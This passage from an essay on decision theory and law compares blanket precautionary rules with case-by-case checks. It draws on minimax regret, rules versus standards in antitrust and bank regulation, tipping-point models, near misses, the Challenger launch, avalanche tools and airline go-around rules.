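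Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Many rules that usually disagree would all recommend the precaution in such a case, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them once the precaution is burdensome or only partly effective. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation do so better. Even so, Gardiner's conditions describe some useful blanket rules fairly well. People don't need a theory of precaution to justify an easy change to a procedure that reliably keeps them away from a catastrophic failure of unknown probability.

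### Proportionality and consistency

Steel's own solution lets the three parts of the rule vary together, subject to proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest of the consistent precautions. He adds that uncertainty should not be a reason for failing to act on a serious threat, so people can't escape the rule by demanding ever more evidence.

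In the arsenic case, a version of the principle that forbade anything that might cause a single death would rule out both the old limit and the new one, so it couldn't justify the change. A version that applied only to credible threats of more than 50 deaths a year would require the stricter limit, because the old one might cause over 100. It wouldn't forbid the stricter limit, because the expense of meeting it might cause about 30.

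Consistency rules out a trigger of 20 deaths, which would catch both limits. It allows a trigger of 50, and also one of 200, which would catch neither. Steel's requirement about uncertainty favours 50 if 100 deaths a year is a serious threat, but people still have to decide what counts as serious. His reply answers the charge of incoherence but leaves much of the decision to whoever sets the trigger.

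Efficiency also affects the choice between a prohibition and a check. If both would reduce the threat far enough and the check is less burdensome, the prohibition isn't proportionate. Someone defending the prohibition has to show that the check would leave too much risk.

### Minimax regret

Other authors have interpreted precaution as minimax regret instead of maximin. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best result possible in the circumstances. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, lists both as conservative choice rules, but they can conflict, and Steel argues that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to both.

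In a single case, the worst outcome is a loss of $L$ from going ahead and $B$ from avoidance, so maximin favours avoidance whenever $L$ is larger than $B$. Minimax regret favours avoidance only when $L$ is more than twice $B$, because the regret from going ahead is $L-B$ if the case fails and the regret from avoiding is $B$ if it was harmless. If avoidance loses one day and a failure loses a day and a half, maximin favours avoidance and minimax regret favours going ahead.

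Neither rule uses probabilities. If failure means losing 100 days and has a known probability of 0.001, going ahead loses 0.1 days on average and avoidance loses one day, yet both rules lead to avoidance. The rules make more sense when people can't estimate the risk.

In an intermediate case, people know only that the risk lies between two values. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), summarises Manski's work on a clinician in this position who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. In the notation used here, minimax regret favours avoidance, which in this example means aggressive treatment, when the midpoint of the range is above $B/L$. If $B/L$ is 1% and the risk is between 0 and 1.5%, the midpoint is 0.75%, so this rule favours watching the patient. A clinician who considered only the worst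 probability, 1.5%, would treat the patient aggressively.

### Giving weight to surprises nobody has listed

All of these rules require a list of what might happen. Dominitz and Manski add a residual state for whatever the list leaves out. Each state gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how fully the decision-maker counts it as possible. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to sum to 1, so the decision-maker can give the residual state a positive degree without lowering the others.

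They drop maximin because weighting it can produce absurd results. If every outcome is at least somewhat good, an impossible state, which has a weight of zero, makes every option's worst weighted value zero, so all the options tie. They keep expected welfare and minimax regret and apply the weights to both.

Suppose that going ahead looks better than avoidance in the listed states. Let $A$ be its total weighted advantage over those states, and $R$ the largest weighted regret that avoidance could cause in any one of them. Let $\mu$ be the weight on the unlisted state. Nobody knows how good each option would be there, but the decision-maker can bound how much better avoidance would be, between $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$. To represent a safe option and one exposed to unpleasant surprises, Dominitz and Manski assume that $\delta_{\min}$ isn't negative. The conditions for choosing avoidance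 are then

$$\text{expected welfare: } \mu\,\delta_{\min} \ge A \qquad\qquad \text{minimax regret: } \mu\,\delta_{\max} \ge R$$

Under expected welfare, going ahead remains better if $\mu\,\delta_{\max} \le A$. Between the two limits, the criterion gives no ranking.

For example, if the failure risk is 0.001, a failure loses 100 days, avoidance takes one day, and the probabilities are the weights, then $A$ is 0.9 and $R$ is 0.999. In this example, the unlisted state has an assumed weight of 0.01.

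| Days that avoidance saves in the unlisted state | Expected welfare | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 50 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 10 to 500 | No ranking | Avoid |
| 100 to 500 | Avoid | Avoid |

Expected welfare favours the safe option only if even the mildest surprise would be bad enough to justify avoidance, whereas minimax regret favours it if the worst surprise would be. If the worst surprise has no upper limit, minimax regret favours avoidance for any positive weight, which is close to what Taleb and colleagues conclude for infinite harm.

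Sunstein's objection still applies if avoidance can also bring bad surprises. If the unlisted state could favour either option by up to 500 days, both have the same maximum regret and the rule favours neither. If avoidance could turn out 600 days worse, minimax regret favours going ahead. The formal treatment supports precaution only where people have reason to think that surprises will mostly count against one option. The bounds and the weight are also hard to justify, since they describe something that nobody has identified. Dominitz and Manski plan to find out whether decision-makers can supply such weights and would use them.

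Unknown kinds of failure weaken a check more than a blanket rule. People measure a check's sensitivity on the kinds of failure they know about, and the check may miss other kinds entirely. Suppose the check that cut the known risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 per approach can't detect another kind of failure with a risk of 0.0005 per approach. The probability of at least one failure in 1,000 approaches is then 45%, not 9.5%. Perfecting the check for known failures would only lower that probability to 39%, while staying away from the sign would prevent both kinds of failure if both come from the approach.

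## Prohibitions and case-by-case review in law

A blanket rule can protect people from failures that nobody has listed, but someone has to work out in advance what it should forbid. For a handful of cases, that may take more effort than it saves. Legislators, regulators and courts deal with large numbers of similar cases, and legal scholars have studied closely when making a rule is worth the effort.

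### Deciding beforehand or afterwards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what someone did. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) gives the example of a rule that lists the substances firms may not release into the water supply. A standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

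Rules and standards differ in degree. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, the standard works almost like a rule. Both can be simple or detailed. Tax codes are rules with thousands of distinctions, and a court applying a standard to a small dispute may look at only a few facts. A blanket rule is therefore one simple kind of rule.

Rules usually take more work to create than standards because lawmakers have to study the question in advance. But standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what a court would decide, and courts have to work out what the standard requires. Kaplow argues that the case for a rule gets stronger the more often the situation arises, since lawmakers design the rule only once.

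Suppose a rule costs $F$ to design and its mistakes cost $r$ per case on average. Reviewing each case costs $k$, and the mistakes made in review cost $e$ per case. Over $n$ cases, the rule costs $F + nr$ and review costs $n(k+e)$, so the rule is cheaper when

$$n(k + e - r) > F$$

With $F = 500$, $k = 2$, $e = 1$ and $r = 2.5$, the rule makes costlier mistakes than review but saves 0.5 per case, so it breaks even at 1,000 cases. The rule would cost 1,000 for 200 cases, compared with 600 for review, and 13,000 for 5,000 cases, compared with 15,000 for review.

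The break-even point is very sensitive to the rule's mistakes. If they cost 2.9 per case, it rises to 5,000 cases, and if they cost 3 or more, no number of cases is enough. Frequency can pay for the design of a rule that is already cheaper per case, but it can't rescue one that isn't. (For a ban on approaching a warning sign, the bracket is the amount by which checking costs more than avoidance in the earlier per-case model.)

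A count of a legal rule's mistakes has to include its effects on people who never go to court. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, imagines draconian punishments for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody would park there, so there would be no trials and no wrong verdicts, but a doctor would also drive past when stopping could save a life. If the police never enforced the ban, there would also be no wrong verdicts, but parked cars would block the hydrants.

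### When the regulator doesn't know the cost of compliance

A regulator may be unable to estimate $r$ because only the people who must obey a rule know what it costs them. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies this problem using the example of bank capital, the owners' money that a bank holds against losses. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but each bank pays for its own and only the bank knows how much that costs.

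In one model of bank regulation, the regulator must set the same capital requirement for every bank. It can announce a rule at the start, or it can use a standard, watching how much capital banks choose to hold before setting the requirement. This kind of standard lets the regulator learn before deciding, though it doesn't involve a separate decision for each bank.

As an invented example, suppose high capital brings a public benefit of 10 per bank and costs some banks 6 and others 16. The regulator thinks it equally likely that 90% or 40% of banks have the lower cost. Requiring high capital from the start gains 0.5 per bank on average. If the regulator could first learn the true share, it would require high capital only when that share was 90%, and the average gain would be 1.5.

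Waiting is therefore worth up to 1 per bank, but banks have to act before they know the requirement. Those that guess too low must raise more capital later, at extra expense, and those that guess too high have wasted money. If these mistakes cost more than 1 per bank on average, the rule is better.

A single large bank can also exploit the delay. Suppose it has the lower cost of 6, but raising the capital late would cost it 11. If it starts with low capital, a regulator who compares costs and benefits at that point will not make it raise more, because 11 is more than the benefit of 10. A rule announced beforehand prevents this if the regulator is sure to enforce it. When there are many small banks, none can influence the requirement this way, and the regulator can often learn enough from their choices to justify the adjustment costs.

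Kotowski and colleagues also discuss charging banks for the harm instead of requiring them to hold more capital. If the charge for holding low capital were 10, banks that could raise more for 6 would do so, and banks that would have to spend 16 would pay the charge. The regulator wouldn't need to know each bank's cost. But financial regulators seldom use such charges. Making banks pay damages afterwards is no substitute, because a bank that caused a massive loss would be unable to pay.

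### Outright bans and the rule of reason

American antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, uses both outright bans and case-by-case review. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes every contract "in restraint of trade" illegal. Manne (2021) points out in *The Rule of Reason as a Discovery Procedure* that this would outlaw nearly all business if courts took it literally. Courts instead judge most conduct under the "rule of reason", by whether it harmed competition in the particular case. Despite its name, the rule of reason is a standard in Kaplow's sense. A few practices are illegal *per se*, whatever their effect. The main one is price fixing, in which competitors agree on what to charge.

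Salop (2017), in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, places these methods on a single scale. A court starts with a presumption, an estimate of how likely a category of conduct is to be harmful, and then updates it with evidence $E$ about the case:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid E)}{P(\text{beneficial} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{harmful})}{P(E \mid \text{beneficial})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{beneficial})}$$

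If a type of conduct is twice as likely to be harmful as beneficial, the presumption of harm is 67%. To bring that probability below one half, a defendant needs evidence that is more than twice as likely to come from beneficial conduct as from harmful conduct. If wrongly allowing harm is also three times as bad as wrongly forbidding a benefit, the evidence must be more than six times as likely.

A court can therefore be right to forbid conduct that is probably beneficial. In one of Salop's examples, conduct has a 60% chance of making consumers \$10 million better off and a 40% chance of making them \$20 million worse off. Allowing it would cost consumers \$2 million on average.

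A strong presumption should be conclusive, making it an outright ban, when the available evidence is unreliable. Salop compares evidence that is correct 90% of the time with evidence that is correct 55% of the time. The table shows how many independent, favourable items of evidence a defendant would need to bring the probability of harm below one half.

| Presumption of harm | Items that are right 90% of the time | Items that are right 55% of the time |
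| --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 1 | 4 |
| 95% | 2 | 15 |

Few defendants could produce 15 independent items that all pointed the same way. Hearing weak evidence against a 95% presumption would almost never change the verdict, so it isn't worth the time. Salop adds that such evidence can cause errors, because judges and juries may misread it.

Unreliable evidence is a reason to stop reviewing cases individually, but it doesn't show whether to forbid them all or allow them all. In *Trenton Potteries* (1927), the Supreme Court wouldn't let price fixers argue that their prices were reasonable, partly because it considered reasonableness too uncertain a test. In *Trinko* (2004), similar doubts about what courts can judge supported the opposite result, and monopolists may lawfully charge high prices. As with any unreliable check, the choice depends on how often the conduct is harmful and how bad it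 would be to forbid harmless conduct or allow harmful conduct.

### Bans under a limited budget

Hoping to avoid mistakes, the US Supreme Court has since the 1970s moved many business practices from outright bans to the rule of reason, under which courts review each case. *The Hidden Rules of a Modest Antitrust* (Woodcock, 2021) argues that this has largely ended enforcement against some of these practices, because enforcers can't afford so many reviews. In 1972, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division opened 20 investigations under the Sherman Act's section on monopolies and filed 13 cases. From 2015 to 2019, it opened an average of two a year and filed none.

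Woodcock's remedy is for the Court to ban a practice in one area so that enforcers have the resources for careful review in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 cases each of two doubtful practices, that 60% of the cases are harmful, and that enforcers can carry out only 100 reviews, which are always right. If both practices need review, 100 cases go unexamined and about 60 harmful ones go ahead. If the Court instead bans one practice, and enforcing the ban takes almost no resources, enforcers can review every case of the other. The only errors are then the 40 or so harmless cases that the ban forbids.

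If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ban is better. But if only 30% of cases were harmful, the ban would forbid 70 harmless cases for every 30 harmful ones it stopped. Woodcock accepts that the answer depends on whether doubtful conduct is mostly harmful, and wants the Court to say openly whether it believes this instead of basing the choice on the budget. When the budget is fixed, reviewing one case means leaving another unexamined.

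The Court now reserves bans for conduct that "always or almost always" restricts competition. Woodcock thinks that even price fixing does not meet this test, since economists have long accepted that it can help consumers by preventing ruinous price wars. The test is much stricter than minimising expected cost requires. In the example above, a ban was the better policy even though 40% of the conduct was harmless.

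Manne agrees that more expensive reviews without bigger budgets will reduce enforcement, other things being equal. But he objects that courts often don't know whether a practice is mostly harmful, so they can't tell whether to ban it. They find out by reviewing many cases in different circumstances, and a ban is justified only once those reviews have shown that the practice is almost always harmful. In the earlier formula, such reviews are part of the design cost. At 2 each, 250 reviews would account for all of $F = 500$.

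This is a good reason not to ban a new practice at once, especially since bans are hard to reverse. In 1911 the Court banned manufacturers from setting minimum resale prices, and it didn't lift the ban until 2007. But the argument depends on reviews taking place. If enforcers bring no cases, courts learn nothing about the practice, and it continues as if it were legal. The cases enforcers do bring don't show how often the practice is harmful overall, because enforcers look for harmful cases.

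Manne also doubts that the decline shows a failure. Cases may be rare because the law deters the worst conduct. Enforcers also brought large suits against Google and Facebook soon after Woodcock's figures end. The number of cases isn't enough to resolve this, since effective deterrence and a lack of enforcement would both reduce it.

### Assumptions that decide the answer

Antitrust scholars call this way of comparing laws the error-cost framework. Under this framework, the best law is the one with the lowest total cost from forbidding harmless conduct, allowing harmful conduct and running the legal process. Baker accepts the framework, which he considers neutral, but objects to the assumptions that opponents of enforcement make when they use it, such as that new competitors soon erode monopolies, that mistaken court decisions last longer than monopolies do, and that courts can't tell harmful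 conduct from ordinary competition.

Assumptions like these can decide the answer before anyone looks at a case. Suppose a wrongly allowed monopoly and a wrongly imposed ban each do the same harm per year. The ban is ten times as harmful if it lasts 50 years and the monopoly lasts 5, but they are equally harmful if both last 50. The ban on minimum resale prices lasted almost a century, but comparing the two mistakes also requires evidence of how long monopolies last.

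Baker takes part in this dispute and wants stronger enforcement than his opponents do. His criticism would apply equally to someone who simply assumed that most doubtful conduct was harmful. Because a law's effect on future conduct is so hard to measure, Salop suggests assuming that the two kinds of mistake do about equal harm unless there is a specific reason not to.

### Between a ban and a full review

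A rebuttable presumption forbids conduct unless someone shows that the particular case is harmless. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court applied one to mergers that give a firm an undue share of the market and make the market significantly more concentrated. The firms must produce evidence clearly showing that their merger is unlikely to reduce competition, so the government doesn't have to prove in each case that such mergers tend to reduce competition.

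Salop distinguishes two ways merging firms can answer a presumption against them. They can show that its factual basis is missing, for example because their market share is smaller than the government thought, and the presumption then disappears. Or they can accept the basis and offer other evidence that the merger is harmless, in which case the presumption still counts against them, but less heavily. Shuttle engineers could similarly have shown that a suspect tile was firmly bonded, or that it was loose but in a place where its loss would do little damage. The second argument should need more support, because the warning sign is still there.

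Presumptions can also lead parties to reveal private information. Salop describes a negligence case in which any one of five doctors might have been at fault. The court presumed negligence even though each doctor had only a 20% chance of being at fault, because the doctors had better access to the evidence. But Woodcock points out that shifting the burden of proof saves enforcers less work than it seems to. They still lose if the defendant proves that the conduct was harmless, so they have to investigate before deciding which cases to bring.

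Another option is a ban with listed exceptions. Suppose that adding exceptions doubles the design cost in the earlier example to 1,000 and reduces the cost of mistakes from 2.5 to 1.5 per case. The ban with exceptions then becomes cheaper than review at about 670 cases, compared with 1,000 for the simple ban, and the simple ban is never the cheapest option. This works only if people can easily verify that an exception applies. An exception for "harmless cases" would require a full review of each case.

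Long lists of rules needn't burden everyone. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which routes vehicles carrying hazardous substances may take. Most drivers can ignore them, while firms that regularly carry such substances will find it worthwhile to learn the details.

Courts can also take a quick first look and carry out a full review only if the answer is still unclear. Salop recommends starting with whichever issue can settle the case most cheaply. If the benefits of some conduct are between \$90 million and \$110 million and the harms are between \$50 million and \$150 million, a court should examine the harms first. Finding that the harms are below \$90 million or above \$110 million would settle the case, but learning the exact benefits would not.

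A quick first look at each case can remove the advantage of a rule. Suppose the first look costs 0.4 and settles 70% of cases, and the rest go on to a full review costing 2. The average cost of review falls from 2 to 1. If the first look raises the cost of mistakes from 1 to 1.2, the total is 2.2 per case. The simple ban loses 2.5 per case through mistakes alone, so it is never worth designing. But if hasty decisions raise the cost of mistakes to 1.6, the total is 2.6, and the ban is cheaper again once there are more than 5,000 cases.

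In *California Dental* (1999), the Supreme Court found that the Federal Trade Commission had condemned a dental association's advertising restrictions after too brief a review. The Court thought it just as plausible that the restrictions helped competition, and held that a brief review was suitable only where the harm was obvious.

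## Rules for people who will misjudge the case

People who check a warning sign often want a particular answer, unlike a court reviewing an advertising restriction, which usually gains nothing from either verdict. A manager who wants to launch, a skier who wants to ski, or a pilot who wants to land may misread the evidence, or hear an alarm and go ahead anyway. So even an informative check can lead to worse results than a rule against approaching the sign.

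In the earlier example, avoiding a case takes one day, a failure loses 100 days, and 2% of cases would fail. People who always follow the better check lose 0.464 days per case on average. If they override a random share $o$ of its alarms, they lose $0.464 + 1.586\,o$ days, so avoiding every case is better once they override more than about a third of the alarms.

That comparison assumes that people obey the ban. If they ignore it in a random share $v$ of cases, the ban loses $1 + v$ days per case. If they ignore the ban as often as they ignore the alarms, the check is better unless they ignore more than about 91% of both. In this example, bias is a reason to prefer the ban only if people are more likely to obey it than to act on an alarm.

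### Plans that later decision-makers abandon

A person's judgement can also change between making a plan and carrying it out. Martimort and Guillouet study this problem in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (2020), using a model with a tipping point at an unknown location. At each moment, a decision-maker chooses a level of activity $x$ and earns $\zeta x - x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = \zeta$. Past activity accumulates into a stock, like carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. When the stock passes the tipping point, the hazard of an irreversible catastrophe jumps permanently.

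If the decision-maker notices the crossing at once, her best plan is to keep activity below $\zeta$ until it happens. After that, caution can no longer affect the hazard, so she raises activity to $\zeta$ to earn what she can. This plan is time-consistent, meaning she will still want to follow it later. Martimort and Guillouet define the precautionary principle as a cap on activity that nobody can change for a fixed period. Here such a cap would only postpone benefits.

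If the crossing goes unnoticed, later decisions depart from the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is an even chance that the stock has already passed the tipping point, and that the hazard is 10% a year if it has and zero if it hasn't. The probability of surviving 10 years is then 68%, and of surviving 20 years, 57%. At the start, a payoff in year 20 is therefore worth 83% as much as the same payoff in year 10, ignoring ordinary discounting.

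In year 10, a decision-maker who still thinks there is a 50% chance of having crossed puts the chance of surviving the next ten years at 68%. She therefore values the payoff in year 20 at 68% of an immediate one. The future seems less valuable to her than it did when she made the plan, so she chooses more activity than she intended.

But after ten years without a catastrophe, she should have lowered her probability of having crossed the tipping point from 50% to 27%. She would then value the later payoff at 83% again and keep to the plan. In the 2020 model, later decision-makers judge whether they have crossed based only on the size of the stock, and ignore how long they have survived. The conflict between plan and action therefore arises because they forget evidence, and uncertainty alone about the tipping point would not cause it.

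Martimort and Guillouet prove that a temporary fixed cap helps if activity would otherwise start high and then fall. This happens when the tipping point is very unlikely to be at a low stock, so early activity seems almost harmless. But the cap can't adjust as the stock grows. Since some activity is always worthwhile in their model, the result supports a temporary limit, not a complete ban.

### Survival as good news

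A decision-maker who does remember the past should treat survival as evidence that the tipping point is still ahead. Although this is good news, it should make her more cautious, because holding back can delay the crossing only if she hasn't already crossed. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) calls this effect on her choices pseudo-learning, because she receives no measurement or other direct signal.

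In their worked example, an activity level of 2 earns the most at any moment. The tipping point has a 90% chance of being at a stock of zero and a 10% chance of being at a stock of 10. Once the stock has passed the tipping point, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a catastrophe would usually come soon. Their formulas give the values in the table.

| Time survived | Probability of having crossed | Best activity | Best activity if the tipping point is known to be at 10 |
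| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 1.85 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.34 | 0.45 |

At first she acts almost as if the future didn't matter, because the damage has probably been done. By time 5 she is nearly sure that the damage hasn't been done, but her early activity has used up much of the distance to the tipping point. From then on, she has to be more careful than someone who knew from the start where the tipping point was.

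Survival is a reason for caution here only because caution is useless after a crossing. When each approach carries its own risk, as in De Lara's example of snakes in long grass, a safe crossing is a reason to be slightly bolder. So having survived so far can support more caution or less, depending on whether the danger comes from something that may already have happened or from the next approach.

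### Caps for biased successors

*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) applies the model to a government whose decision-makers keep changing. A constitution can't list the right level of activity for every possible stock, so it leaves the choice to whoever is in office. Each new decision-maker starts with the same probability $p$ that the tipping point was at zero, and ignores the evidence from survival before she took office. A well-informed planner would start with probability $q$ and update it using that evidence.

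If $p$ is larger than $q$, the decision-makers are too pessimistic. They think they have probably crossed the tipping point already, so they see little point in holding back. Guillouet and Martimort prove that a very brief cap on activity at the start then improves welfare, if the other possible tipping point is either close enough or far enough away. They don't prove it for distances in between or for longer caps.

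The same formula does not justify such a cap when $p$ equals $q$. Forgetting is harmless at the beginning, when there is no record of survival to forget. A longer cap might still help, as it can in the 2020 model. If $p$ is smaller than $q$, the decision-makers are too optimistic and therefore too cautious, and the planner may do better with a floor that forces them to act more. As an alternative to caps, Guillouet and Martimort suggest an independent agency with a long memory, which should behave more like the planner and have less need of a blunt limit.

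*Acting in the Darkness*, an earlier version of Guillouet and Martimort (2024), is about caution that no rule has imposed. Each decision-maker sees the current stock but not whether her predecessors departed from the expected path. If she secretly does more than expected, her successors won't realise that they are more likely to have crossed the tipping point, so they won't respond by acting more boldly. This makes extra activity less attractive to her. Everyone ends up too cautious, and because they all expect low activity, they stay optimistic that the tipping point is still ahead, which seems to justify the caution.

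Guillouet and Martimort report that the welfare loss from this excess caution may be small, because activity differs from the best path mainly at early dates. The support for this is weak. They base it on simulations that they offer on request but don't print, and the claim no longer appears in the main text of the 2026 version.

The claim is compatible with the benefit of caps, because the two groups of decision-makers err in opposite directions. Those who ignore survival and start out too pessimistic do too much, and a cap restrains them. Those who can't see their predecessors' actions already do too little, and a cap could only hold them back further. Someone designing a rule for biased people therefore has to know which way they err, not just that they are biased. Neither paper estimates how much a cap would help in practice.

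### Near misses

Experiments on near misses give some evidence of which way people tend to misjudge risk. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. A near miss can show both that nothing terrible happened and that something nearly did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks a flight's risk of disaster is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, an average of 12.5%. If he records only that a flight returned safely, his estimate should fall slightly, to 11.9%. But suppose the flight came back with a damaged seal, and that safe returns with this damage make up 10% of flights if the risk is low and 40% if it is high. His estimate should then rise to 17%, so treating the flight as a plain success moves it in the wrong direction.

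In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but clearly different ones after a failure. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to investigate near misses.

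In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures and gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People who read the paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This matters when designing a check, because someone can calculate a risk correctly and then act on a feeling that contradicts it.

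In these studies, people's judgement failed under controlled conditions. The participants had no rule to follow and nobody suffered from their choices, so the studies don't show that a rule would have done better.

They also suggest that the bias can be corrected. In scenarios such as a household facing a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm, Tinsley and colleagues found that people took more risk when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that hadn't occurred, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. Changing how an organisation describes its near misses might therefore reduce the need for a rule.

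### The Challenger launch

The best-known case of people growing used to near misses is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected that the data didn't establish that temperature mattered, partly because gas had also got past a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle launched at about 31°F, a joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

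In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argues that engineers and managers had for years found damage, analysed it, judged it acceptable and flown again. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more normal, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. She rejects the common explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. The final discussion largely followed NASA's procedures, which required numerical evidence that the engineers didn't have ready.

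The evidence existed, but the engineers had concentrated on the flights with damaged seals, which hid the link between cold and damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights and counted damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used only data from before the accident and estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F as at least 13%. They estimated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

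So an informative check was available and the people responsible misjudged the case. A rule against launching below 53°F would also have prevented this launch. But a single flight that people study because it ended in disaster can't show how many harmless launches such a rule would have delayed, or whether anyone would have chosen that temperature without hindsight. (The engineers took it from one earlier flight.)

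Vaughan's account also suggests that more rules would not have been enough. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the seals, then waived it for every flight that followed. A constraint that managers can waive after looking at each flight amounts to a case-by-case check, and it has the same weakness as the judgement it was supposed to restrain.

### Rules for avalanche terrain

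Backcountry skiers face a similar choice. They can examine the snow and judge whether a slope will hold, or follow a rule to stay off whenever certain signs are present. Several European tools combine the official danger rating with slope features such as steepness. In another method, skiers count obvious clues, including recent avalanches nearby and fresh snow, and should avoid the slope when there are too many.

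In *An evaluation of rule-based decision tools for travel in avalanche terrain*, McCammon and Hägeli (2007) applied such tools to records of more than 700 accidents in the United States and calculated the share that people would have avoided by following each tool. Most of the accidents happened in conditions that the tools would have ruled out.

Accident reports, like the records of historical collapses, can show a tool's sensitivity but not its false-alarm rate, because skiers who come home safely seldom file reports. A tool that forbids most of the trips that end in an accident might also forbid most safe trips. Reports also often omit some of the clues, so the result depends partly on how researchers fill the gaps.

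The study therefore shows that a rule would have done better than the victims' decisions on the days they had accidents. It doesn't show whether the rule is better over a whole winter, counting the good days skiers would give up. It also doesn't show that judgement failed, since some victims may have known nothing about avalanches and made no real check.

McCammon's earlier work on American accidents is more relevant to judgement. He found that groups with advanced training exposed themselves to about as much danger on familiar slopes as groups with little training. This suggests familiarity led people to disregard what they knew. But his data also come from accident records, which leave out trained groups who turned back on familiar slopes.

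### Landings that crews should have abandoned

Airlines have a rule much like those for avalanche terrain, and they have records of the flights that went well. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast, too high or poorly lined up. Under the usual rules, a crew whose approach isn't stable by 1,000 feet in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather, must go around (abandon the landing and climb away). The captain isn't supposed to consider whether this particular landing would probably be fine.

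The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation that studies aviation accidents, reports that around 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue about 97% of those to a landing. Only about one in 1,000 approaches, then, is unstable and ends in a go-around. The foundation also examined 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway, and concluded that going around could have prevented 83% of them.

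The figures clearly show that crews ignore the rule, but they are weaker evidence that crews' judgement is bad, because nearly all of these landings end safely. The 83% comes from accidents, so it has the same limitation as the avalanche study. The foundation also reports that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. To show that strict obedience would be safer overall, someone would have to compare the harm from continued unstable approaches with the harm from roughly 30 times as many go-arounds.

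A crew's safe landings can't settle the question either. A pilot who has continued 50 unstable approaches without an accident can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of an accident is below about 6% per landing, and a 6% accident rate would be far too high for an airline. Yet 50 safe landings probably feel like strong evidence that the rule is too strict, much as near misses made people in the experiments feel safer.

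This happens in the opening example, where people ignore the ban as readily as they would an alarm. A rule with 3% compliance protects hardly anyone, however good it would be if crews followed it. One of the foundation's remedies was to make the criteria seem more realistic to crews, so a more permissive rule might prevent more accidents than a stricter one that crews have learned to ignore.

### The objection from rule worship

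Some pilots may be right to continue an unstable approach. If a captain knew that landing was safer than going around, insisting on the rule would seem absurd. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made this objection in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), where he imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. He thinks people who are rushed or biased should follow it. But someone who has worked out the consequences, is completely confident that she is impartial and knows that breaking the rule would be better has no reason left to obey, and Smart calls obeying anyway rule worship.

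Most replies accept his conclusion about such a person but deny that real people are often in her position. Real people have to act on their belief that they have found an exception, and they may be wrong. Suppose that 1% of cases are true exceptions, that a person recognises 90% of them, and that she wrongly sees an exception in 5% of ordinary cases. In 10,000 cases she correctly identifies 90 exceptions and wrongly identifies 495, so she is right only about 15% of the time when she believes she has found one. Acting on that belief is better on average than following the rule only if the gain from a justified exception is more than 5.5 times the loss from a mistaken one.

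This is a base-rate argument. By Good's theorem, a person who applied it correctly to herself would lose nothing by examining each case, and she would usually still obey. A firm rule is useful because people tend to ignore their own error rate, especially when they want the exception to be real.

R. M. Hare (1981), in *Moral Thinking*, built this point into a theory with two levels. At the critical level, people with time and good information choose the principles that would have the best results if people accepted them. At the intuitive level, they follow those principles in ordinary life out of firm habit. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias wouldn't need the habits. Human beings lack time and information and easily find excuses for themselves, so Hare thinks that someone who looks for exceptions under pressure will often talk herself into a false one. Someone who follows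 the rule for this reason doesn't worship it, because she is relying on its results, as Smart would want.

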